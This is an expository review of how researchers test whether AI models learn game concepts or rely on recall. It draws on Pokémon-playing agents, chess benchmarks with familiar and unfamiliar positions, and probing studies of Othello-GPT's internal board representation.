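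The weakest model in that experiment, Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, reached only 20% of the milestones in the minimal harness and did worse in the self-editing one. It apparently couldn't write or use its own tools well enough for them to help. As of March 2026, no open-source model had finished a Pokémon role-playing game.

Critics of the 2025 results argued that success in a famous game depended on support built for that game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about game-playing systems in general, that broad training lets models use more kinds of interface but the systems still rely on structure specific to each game. For Pokémon, the argument about the harness is now much weaker, because Fable 5 did without the text map and the specialist helpers. The argument about recall has not weakened, because FireRed is as well documented as any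 game in the series.

### Altered and unfamiliar games

The obvious way to separate recall from learning is to change the game. Two of the Gemini runs used altered games, but neither alteration was a strong test. Zhang's run of Blue used a patch that replaced the graphics with those of a later Pokémon generation. The patch changed the game's appearance and kept its rules, as a concept test should, but the harness described the game in text, so the model barely needed the graphics.

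Yellow Legacy is a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow that changes many of the Pokémon and the trainers' teams. Its region and story are mostly the same as the original's, so a remembered route still works. Memory of the original was less help in preparing for battles, especially on hard mode. Gemini needed about 18 attempts to beat the Elite Four and rewrote its battle instructions many times between attempts. This shows that it could keep adjusting a strategy until it won, but not which changes mattered or whether the final instructions would work against other opponents.

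A stronger test would alter facts that a walkthrough reader relies on. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using randomisers, programs that shuffle parts of a game, to vary starting conditions such as the player's first Pokémon. A tester could go further and change what the thirsty guard wants, where each door leads, or which types are strong against which others. If water attacks no longer hurt fire Pokémon, a model that relies on memory would keep using those attacks, while one that learns from play should stop after a few battles.

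The same model would have to play the original and the altered game in the same harness, several times each. The gap between the two scores would estimate how much the model depends on recall. The testers would also have to check the harness for answers. The hand-built harness in *Continual Harness*, for example, includes a chart of type strengths and a damage calculator. If the testers updated the chart to match the altered rules, the model could look up what it was supposed to learn, and if they didn't, the chart would give it wrong information.

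Another option is to use an unpublished game. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) built a fantasy role-playing game called Dogwood, which no walkthrough covers. Their agent was told to "win the game" and completed the main quest, playing for more than 45 minutes. It could do this with a small OpenAI model, at a median cost of $0.69 per run.

The agent had no memory of the quest, so it had to find its objectives by exploring. But it had a lot of help with everything else. Its tools let it talk to a named character, walk to a place or fetch an item with a single command, and the main runs skipped combat. Dogwood also follows fantasy-game conventions, so a model trained on text about other fantasy games can predict that villagers hand out quests. Benchmarks such as AutumnBench use newly made games to test more directly what a player has learned.

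### Partial credit

Full playthroughs are expensive to run, and a yes-or-no score gives zero both to an agent that loses to the Champion and to one that never leaves the starting room. Benchmark designers therefore give credit for progress. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, sets the goal in Pokémon Red as beating Brock, the first gym leader. The score is the share of 12 storyline events that the agent triggers on the way, so an agent that triggers nine scores 75%. A perfect score covers only the first of the game's eight gyms.

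Orak gives the model the player's location, team, items and on-screen text in written form, and lets it choose between high-level tools and individual buttons. One system may therefore score higher than another because it uses the tools better. In Orak's experiments across all its games, models gained little from visual input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similarly gained little from it.

Milestones also take unequal amounts of time. *The PokeAgent Challenge* divides its stretch of Emerald into 15 milestones. At the human record pace, the player reaches the 14th, entering the first gym, after 12 minutes and 42 seconds, and the 15th, beating the gym's leader, after 17 minutes and 27 seconds. An agent that enters the gym but loses every battle there has completed 93% of the milestones, but the last one takes up more than a quarter of the record time.

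*GameWorld*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that play from images, reports progress and success as separate rates, which helps because an average can hide very different behaviour. An agent that gets 90% of the way through each of ten tasks would have a progress rate of 90% and a success rate of 0%. An agent that finishes five of the tasks and makes no progress on the rest would have 50% for both. The first agent probably has trouble with the final steps, while the second is probably missing something that half the tasks require.

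That helps show where an agent fails, but both rates measure completion. In Orak, an agent that remembers the route to Brock gets the same score as one that works it out, because both trigger the same 12 events.

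## Chess: puzzle scores and unfamiliar positions

A walkthrough is little help in chess, because the opponent's replies soon take most games beyond the published openings, and there are far too many possible positions for a model to have memorised a move for each. But many patterns recur, such as a king trapped on the back row behind its own pawns, and a player who knows the usual move for each pattern can often find a good move without working it out. Models are often tested on puzzles, which show a position and ask for the best move, and many puzzles depend on these patterns.

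### A small model that solves puzzles

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a small language model called KinGPT only on chess positions, each paired with its best move. KinGPT has 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and outputs only a move. The strongest version learned from 13.4 million pairs, nearly all from puzzles on Lichess, a free chess site. Tang tested it on 100 new puzzles in each of 20 themes, such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. It chose the right first move in 70.3% of the puzzles.

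Tang compared it with C1-4B, which has 160 times as many parameters. C1-4B is a general language model adapted to chess puzzles, and its developers suggested that it could explain its moves in terms people would understand. C1-4B scored 53.6% on the same 20 themes.

A puzzle score alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding. KinGPT's score roughly shows how well a player can do without the concept. If a tiny model can reach 70% after seeing enough similar examples, a score of 54% is no reason to think that another model has learned the concept of a fork.

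KinGPT's score shows that the puzzles don't require much understanding of chess. The comparison doesn't show that C1-4B lacks chess concepts, because it could have some understanding and still get many of the puzzles wrong. A mathematician, for example, understands multiplication but is worse at long multiplication than a pocket calculator.

The two scores also come from different puzzles. By mid-May 2026 the developers of C1-4B had not released the model or their puzzle sample, so Tang had to draw a new sample for KinGPT and use the published score for C1-4B. Elsewhere in the paper, Tang quotes an average of 48.1% for C1-4B without explaining why it differs from the 53.6%. KinGPT leads by more than 16 points on either figure, too large a gap to be due to chance, but one sample could be easier than the other.

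Tang has another reason to distrust C1-4B's explanations. In the last stage of training, the developers rewarded the model only for choosing the engine's best move, without checking whether the reasoning before it made sense. Tang also cites work by Valmeekam and colleagues in which replacing a model's reasoning with incorrect or incoherent text left its accuracy unchanged or raised it. A sensible explanation beside a correct move may therefore have had no part in producing the move.

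Tang trained another version of KinGPT on whole games instead of puzzles. On checkmate puzzles it found the best move in 2.2% of positions, compared with 81.7% for the version trained only on puzzles, and only 28.3% of its answers were legal moves. We can't tell from this whether practice at games transfers to puzzles, because the model had not yet learned how the pieces move. Its training data had only 54,681 positions, compared with 13.3 million for the puzzle version, and its training run was a twentieth as long.

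Tang calls KinGPT unable to generalise outside chess puzzles. That may be true, but Tang tested it only on puzzles.

### When an engine supplies the skill

Some chess scores come mostly from software attached to the language model, as with the more elaborate Pokémon harnesses. Queen, a chess model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, combines a network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero with a small language model that turns the network's analysis of the board into a move and an explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen is rated 2697 on Elo, the standard chess scale, and the engine network alone is rated 2987. When the researchers removed the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

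The language model had learned to rely on the network, so 514 may understate what it could have learned to do alone. But someone who judged only by Queen's fluent explanations and grandmaster-level rating would badly overestimate the language model's own chess ability.

Tang also gave engine help to RedPajama 3B, a general model that on its own found the best move in only 1.2% of positions from checkmate puzzles. The engine rejected each illegal or unhelpful answer, listed the legal moves and let the model try again, up to ten tries in all. The score rose to 21.2%, but the model may have contributed almost nothing to that gain. The lists in Tang's two worked examples contain 50 and 32 moves, and someone who picked nine different moves at random from a list of 40 would find a single winning move 22.5% of the time.

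### Three grades of familiarity

Researchers can also keep the rules of chess the same and vary how familiar the position is. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models whether the first four moves of a game were legal, first from the normal starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. Moving a knight to f3 is one of the most common first moves in chess. After the swap, knights still move the same way, but none can reach f3 on the first move, so the move is illegal.

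Chess was one of 11 tasks that Wu and colleagues altered in this way. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. They also asked the models where the knights and bishops started, to check whether the models had registered the altered set-up. Without that check, a model that overlooked the instruction would look the same as one that couldn't apply the rules.

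In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested newer models on 1,500 positions, 500 in each of three grades.

The familiar positions come from openings that strong players often use. Each position appears at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games by players with international ratings of 2200 or more. A model's training data very probably included these positions, along with advice about what to play.

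For the intermediate grade, a program started from the normal set-up and played ten random legal moves for each side. Pleiss and colleagues threw out any position that was in the database. The remaining boards are new but still look roughly like the early part of a game.

For the unfamiliar grade, the program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The boards obey basic constraints, such as no pawns on impossible squares, but many could never arise in a real game. Pleiss and colleagues based the number of pieces on 50 simulated games, in which they looked up every position. Positions missing from the database had about 20 pieces on average.

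The models received each board as a line of text that lists its rows in order, with letters for pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares. For example, "3r4" is a row with three empty squares, a black rook and four more empty squares. To detect that the rook is attacking something further down the board, a model has to match up characters from different parts of the text.

### Centipawn loss

Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by its centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, evaluates the position before and after the move to calculate the loss.

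In one of the intermediate positions, White was 338 centipawns ahead, slightly more than the value of a knight. GPT-3.5 suggested a pawn move that would let Black win a piece, turning White's lead into a deficit of about 375. Stockfish preferred a quiet bishop move that would have kept the lead. GPT-3.5's move had a centipawn loss of 713. A loss below 10 means a move is practically as good as the engine's choice, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder.

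The scale stops at 1,000, and an illegal move gets the same score as a move that allows checkmate, so the average mixes two kinds of failure. Outside the familiar openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored worse than a program that picks legal moves at random, partly because the random program is never penalised for an illegal move. Counting illegal moves separately makes the results easier to interpret.

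### Illegal moves

The table gives the share of answers that were not legal moves. The GPT-5 results date from autumn 2025 and the others from March 2026. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model may reason before it answers.

| Model and reasoning effort | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
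| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 rows give each move as a starting and a finishing square, while the other rows use standard chess notation. In standard notation, GPT-5's rate with minimal reasoning in unfamiliar positions was at least 70%.

Pleiss and colleagues, with good reason, consider illegal moves better evidence than weak ones. A strong move may be harder to find on an unfamiliar board, for people as well as models. But a bishop moves diagonally on every board, and a player can check whether a move is legal without judging strategy. Someone who knows the rules might need longer on an unfamiliar board but should still be able to follow them.

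They support this with a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan, in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that used either the usual piece symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed people down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time. The experiment changed the notation and used a simplified task, so it is only indirect evidence about randomly filled boards.

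Two details of the test make the figures for unfamiliar positions look worse than they should. First, Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude Opus 4.6's answers to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude reached the limit on 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions because it began reasoning in ordinary text, although the instructions asked only for a move and a short justification. Running out of tokens is a different kind of failure from making an illegal move, and without those 200 answers Claude's failure rate falls from 72.0% to 54.3%. The positions where it started to reason may well have been the harder ones, so 54.3% isn't its true rate either.

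Check is a bigger factor in illegal moves. The player to move is in check in 54.0% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 3.4% of the intermediate ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of illegal moves in the unfamiliar positions occur when the player is in check.

A player in check usually has only a few legal replies, so someone who overlooks the check and plays a natural-looking move will probably break the rules. In a quiet position, a careless move is often legal anyway, because most natural-looking moves are. The unfamiliar boards make it much easier to break the rules by accident, although the rules are the same and Pleiss and colleagues argue that checking legality is no harder on these boards.

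The intermediate positions are a fairer comparison. They have nearly as many pieces as the familiar ones and more legal moves on average (31 compared with 26), and only 17 of them involve a check. Even if Gemini had made illegal moves in all 17, it would still have made 24 in the other positions, compared with one in the whole familiar set. Claude would have made at least 68, compared with 11. At the lowest reasoning settings, both models made illegal moves more often on less familiar boards, and check can't explain the increase.

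The test doesn't show whether the models read the position correctly before choosing those moves. Pleiss and colleagues did not try other ways of describing the board, and they acknowledge that an unusual line of text may break into less familiar fragments when a model reads it. They regard dependence on familiar fragments as a failure of generalisation in its own right. But this dependence is a failure to read the position, and a model that gets a rook's square wrong may still apply the rules for moving rooks correctly. Researchers could use a check like the one Wu and colleagues used, asking the model to list the pieces and their squares, or to say whether its king is in check, before it chooses a move. Researchers can also look for a representation of the board inside a model, as they have done with Othello.

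### What reasoning changed for GPT-5

Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at what they call minimal and moderate effort. The extra reasoning cut its average centipawn loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones. It also eliminated illegal moves in familiar and intermediate positions.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 11.7 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 298.8 in unfamiliar ones. The first is what an advanced human player might manage, and the second is like giving away a knight or bishop with every move. The loss in unfamiliar positions was about 25 times the loss in familiar ones, up from about 16 times with less reasoning.

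Pleiss and colleagues take the wider ratio as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models use what they remember. They also note that GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per unfamiliar position and about 3,400 per familiar one, yet its relative improvement per thousand tokens was smaller on the unfamiliar positions.

The data fit a more favourable reading at least as well. GPT-5's loss fell by more than 500 centipawns in unfamiliar positions and by about 40 in familiar ones, because there was little left to gain there. The ratio grew because the familiar score was nearly perfect. The lower gain per token isn't surprising either, since a player without a ready-made plan has to calculate more.

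With minimal reasoning, the legal moves GPT-5 chose in unfamiliar positions were no better than random ones, with an average loss of 537. With moderate reasoning, the average loss for legal moves was 186. Memory of similar positions can't explain much of this improvement, because Pleiss and colleagues designed these boards to resemble nothing in the record. GPT-5 must have been working out at least some of the consequences of its moves.

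Most of GPT-5's remaining illegal moves involved check. With moderate reasoning, it made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check and, judging by its total, in about 1% of the others. It could nearly always move the pieces correctly in unfamiliar positions, but it sometimes missed an attack on its king or failed to find a legal way out.

Pleiss and colleagues report that progress is slowing, because the average loss over all positions fell by 33% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o but by only 14% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That comparison uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. At moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5's average loss was about 128, compared with 540 for GPT-4o, a fall of 76%. Reasoning was one of the main improvements between the two models, so a comparison that leaves most of it out measures progress poorly. All the models in the experiment have since had successors.

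### Novelty and difficulty

The unfamiliar boards differ from the familiar ones in several ways at once. They have fewer pieces, broken pawn structures and uneven sides, and a single mistake can do far more damage. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess engine that never made an illegal move, had average losses ranging from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three grades, which suggests that mistakes do much more damage in some grades than in others.

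Pleiss and colleagues try to allow for this by dividing each model's loss by the loss from random legal moves in the same grade, though they admit that this only partly solves the problem. They have no human scores on these positions. Strong human players rely heavily on recognising familiar groups of pieces, so they might play much worse in these positions too. A drop in the models' move quality alone therefore can't show that they generalise less well than people do.

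They argue that no position can be both far from recorded games and structurally just like them, since an odd structure is what makes a position unfamiliar. As a compromise, they propose that future work use rare positions that could occur in a real game and match them to common ones by material and number of legal moves. Matching them by whether the king is in check as well would remove the largest complication in the present results. They also propose giving models the full list of legal moves, which would separate choosing a good move from finding a legal one.

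### A chess model that kept to the rules

Researchers can be sure what a model has seen if they train it themselves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer on chess alone. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind today's language models. This one has 270 million parameters and learned from about 528 million positions, each paired with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish.

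Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million positions of two types from the training data. One type had more pieces of some kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and the other had two bishops of the same side on squares of the same colour. Both can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. Removing them ensured that both types were new to the model. The researchers also tested it on starting positions with the back row shuffled, as in the variant Chess960, and on artificial boards where White has 3 to 15 knights.

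The table shows how often the model's move was legal and how often it was among Stockfish's preferred moves.

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
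| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The software did not force the model to choose legal moves, so the first column is good evidence that it had learned how pieces move in a way that carried over to new boards. A model that had only stored common moves for common positions would have had trouble with 15 knights. During training, the tested model first learned to move only its own pieces, which also suggests that it learned the rules in parts.

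The quality of the model's moves carried over less well, although the figures need careful interpretation. A Chess960 starting position usually has several reasonable moves, so missing Stockfish's first choice means little. With only about 20 legal moves, a random choice would be in Stockfish's top ten about half the time, well below the model's 88.8%. On the boards full of knights, the model mostly followed the rules but played badly.

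Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play whole games. It adapted its play to Chess960 to some extent but was weaker than engines that search through possible continuations. The gap was smaller in games against people on Lichess.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pleiss and colleagues, but the most unusual boards in this experiment never put the player to move in check, the situation that produced most of the illegal moves in the other experiment. On the boards full of knights, White is to move and Black has only a king, which can't give check. Starting positions don't involve check either. The models also differ. This one was trained on half a billion chess positions, while a general language model learns chess from whatever its training text contains. This model's success shows that this kind of network can learn rules that carry over to unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't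 show that Claude or Gemini has done so.

The experiment also weakens Tang's case against KinGPT. Mészáros and colleagues trained their model on pairs of a position and a best move, as Tang did, and it still learned to move pieces legally on boards unlike any in its training data, so learning from such pairs doesn't limit a model to matching patterns. KinGPT is a tenth of the size and was trained mostly on puzzles, so it may have learned much less, but finding out would require testing it on shuffled or overfilled boards.

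### New puzzles and a secret game

A puzzle benchmark can avoid repeating published puzzles by generating its own. The 100 positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) come from simulated games that begin with six random moves by each side. Stockfish continues each game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength is used to find positions where the player missed the single best move. The program discards most positions where that move is an obvious capture, which makes the answer harder to guess.

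When the benchmark came out in December 2025, no leading model scored 40%. That figure is a year old and may not hold for current models. Epoch AI released a second version in October 2026 and reran every model it could. An outside audit had found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget without submitting a move, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Pleiss experiment. The new version prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off, and to answer immediately if it has used its whole budget. Scores stayed broadly similar, so unfinished answers had not lowered the original scores much overall.

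Epoch also tested five human players on 20 puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%, while a player rated 2265 scored 50%. With so few puzzles, one lucky guess adds five percentage points. Judging by the models' scores, these puzzles were also slightly harder than the full set. Still, the results show that strong players who spend a few minutes on each position normally score well below 100%.

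The puzzles are new, but Epoch has published the program that generates them, so a developer could produce millions of similar chess puzzles and train on those without seeing the 100 in the benchmark. KinGPT shows how well a small model can do after that kind of training. Running KinGPT on Epoch's puzzles would be an easy way to estimate how much of a score could come from learning ordinary puzzle patterns.

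Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) tries to prevent such preparation by keeping the game secret. Epoch says only that it is a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known game. The set-up is otherwise close to that of the chess benchmark, with 100 positions in text form, each with a single best move. An illegal move counts as incorrect, while an answer with no recognisable move counts as unanswered and gets no credit. Developers who don't know the game can't generate practice puzzles for it, whereas they could still generate chess puzzles if only the test positions were secret.

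Both benchmarks are among the 59 that Epoch AI combines into its index of general capabilities. Training a model on chess puzzles would raise its chess score, and possibly its place in the index, without making it better at anything else.

Epoch doesn't publish the mystery game's prompt, example positions or the models' answers, so outsiders can't tell whether a model failed because it didn't know the rules, misread the board or chose a poor move. They also can't judge how different the variant is from the well-known game, or whether remembered strategy would help or mislead a model. Pleiss and colleagues had the positions and answers from their own test, so they could tell that most illegal moves in unfamiliar positions involved check. Only Epoch can do the same analysis for the mystery game.

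## Othello: legal moves and knowledge of the board

Pleiss and colleagues could count a chess model's illegal moves but couldn't tell whether the model represented the board correctly when it chose them. If a model is small enough, researchers can search inside it for a representation of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello games.

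Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out who owns each disc requires following all the captures.

Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, the same number as KinGPT. Its input represented each move as an arbitrary symbol, one for each of the 60 playable squares, and did not indicate that the squares form a grid. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an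 untrained network.

Memorising games can't explain the model's low error rate. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, and the retrained model still had an error rate of only 0.02%. But the model could have learned regularities in the move lists, such as how rarely corners are legal early on, without representing the board.

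### Reading and editing the board

As a transformer processes a list of moves, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use these numbers to predict whether a square is empty, black or white. If a probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain information about the board.

Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the model's activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe might itself work out the board instead of finding it in the model. Li and colleagues partly controlled for this by testing the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It got at least 25% of squares wrong, so it couldn't reconstruct the board from just any record of the moves.

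In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for probes trained on colour. The first linear probes had failed because researchers labelled the discs by colour, while the model encodes them relative to the player about to move.

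A model could still contain this information without using it, so Li and colleagues edited the activations. For example, they might change the activations until the probe classified one white disc as black, then check whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. They found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unedited.

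The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is the best evidence that the model uses a board, because no list of moves in its training data could have led to those positions. Nanda and colleagues got similar results on ordinary boards with a simpler edit that added a single direction to the activations at each layer.

The model's internal representation of the board only partly explains how it predicts legal moves. From about halfway through a game, the model often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then and the remaining ones are increasingly likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the model combines this rule with its knowledge of the board.

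### Different routes to the same position

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed ways to test for a world model using only a model's outputs. A world model is a representation of how an environment works that can be used to predict outcomes. A model with a good world model should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and differently if they lead to different positions.

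Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows until it is full. A move is legal if the column has room, so the position is just the number of discs in each column.

- The openings 1-2 and 2-1 lead to the same position, so exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A model that accepts a continuation after one and rejects it after the other fails the compression test.
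- The openings 1-1 and 2-2 lead to different positions, but all seven columns are open in both, so the next move can't distinguish them. The shortest continuation that can is five moves long. Playing 1-1-1-1-1 is legal after 2-2 but overfills the first column after 1-1. A model that accepts it after both fails the distinction test.

A player who chooses columns at random treats all openings alike, and so passes every compression test but fails every distinction test. If the grid had 1,000 rows, this player's next move would be legal in more than 99% of positions.

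Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on lists of turns from Manhattan taxi routes. In the table, precision measures what share of the differences a model draws between positions are real, and recall measures what share of the real differences it detects.

| Model | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
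|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 94.83% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, random routes | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The taxi model trained on shortest routes shows that legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model knows the underlying board or map. Its turns were almost always legal, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, but it usually treated two routes to the same intersection differently. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, it completed a valid route only 8% of the time.

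The Othello model trained on random games passed these tests, which supports the claim that it learned the board. Li and colleagues had already found large differences between the two Othello models in how often they made illegal moves and how accurately probes could recover the board from them, although Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests had shown the two performing similarly.

The championship model's compression score of zero probably makes it look worse than it is. For each pair of openings, the test samples 30 continuations of one opening, and the pair fails if any of them contains a move that the model gives less than a 1% chance after the other opening. A model of expert play gives many legal moves a very low chance, so small differences in its predictions can cause a failure. The detour results are harder to dismiss. With 10% of moves replaced at random, the championship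 model finished only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other version. But the other version had nearly 180 times as many training games, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the type of game.

Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating plans, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this figure is weak evidence about current models.

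### A good map behind the wrong turns

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the taxi model trained on random routes was far from recovering the map of Manhattan. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets with physically impossible directions.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the model's internal record of the taxi's position to see whether it would choose a correct turn for the new intersection. For 94% of intersections, it did so in more than half of the trials.

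The model's mistakes came mainly from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection can interfere with it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else.

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection. The failures came during the long continuations. Strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

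So the low compression score reflected unreliable use of the map, much as a poor harness can hide a concept that a model has. The conclusion about the shortest-route model is better supported, because Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections with the same accuracy.

### Retraining the model on a new task

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to test what it carries over to a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this test called an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when both fit the data.

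For Othello, every board was given a random label, 0 or 1, and the model was retrained to predict the label from the list of moves. This was done 100 times, with new labels and only 100 examples each time. The test was whether the retrained models gave the same answer for different move lists that led to the same board, and different answers for different boards often enough. It used 210 openings that contained the same ten moves in different orders, so that a model could not succeed just by noticing which moves were in the list.

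The table compares a transformer trained on Othello with an untrained one. In the first two rows, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative. The other rows come from a separate experiment in which the models learned to answer ordinary questions about the board.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.843 | 0.624 |
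| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Comparison of discs along the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The Othello-trained transformer predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time, but it did no better than the untrained one in the first row and worse in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the trained transformer doesn't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

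That conclusion seems too strong, because training on Othello helped in all of the bottom three rows. The random labels are also an odd test of understanding. A learner who knows Othello might reasonably expect similar boards to have similar labels, and that expectation would lower its score in the second row. The untrained network, which knows nothing about Othello, scored higher in that row, so a model can do well on random labels without knowledge of the board.

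The trained model was more likely to mistakenly give two different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.458 for those pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The model seems to have relied most on the features of the board that its original training rewarded.

In a more striking example from the same paper, a transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but after retraining to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a transformer with access to a long history of the orbit fitted ellipses to past positions, while one with a short history learned something closer to Newton's laws. As with the coin in CoinRun, the training set-up determined which of two successful solutions the model learned.

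### A board or a collection of local rules?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on the neurons inside Othello-GPT, argues that the model relies on many small rules, each covering a few squares. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. This rule is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the error. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps the model predict when corners and edges become legal.

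Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for short, readable rules that describe the model's neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Such rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. To test the rules, they switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. This lowered the move's probability nearly twice as much when that diagonal made the move legal as when a different pattern did. The effect was incomplete, and the other neurons appear to do something harder to describe.

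These findings are compatible with Othello-GPT having learned the board, because many of the local rules are steps in working out who owns each square. Commenters on the 2024 report pointed out that the model has to check many parts of the board in parallel, because it has only eight layers and following the captures one at a time could take up to 60 steps. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs many local checks.

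A learned board best explains why edits work on unreachable positions and why the random-games model copes with detours. Local rules better explain the shortcuts late in the game and the occasional illegal move. They may also explain a weakness in chess models. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) searches for legal move sequences that make chess-trained models predict an illegal move, and finds the models' implicit world models unsound. Such a search can expose gaps in a model that makes few mistakes in ordinary games.

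Grouping boards by their legal moves does not by itself show that a model relies on local rules, because Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model with the accurate map. That model represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly. Confusing two of them often does no harm, since the same turns are legal at both. During training, a smaller taxi model seemed to learn these groups first and separate the individual intersections later.

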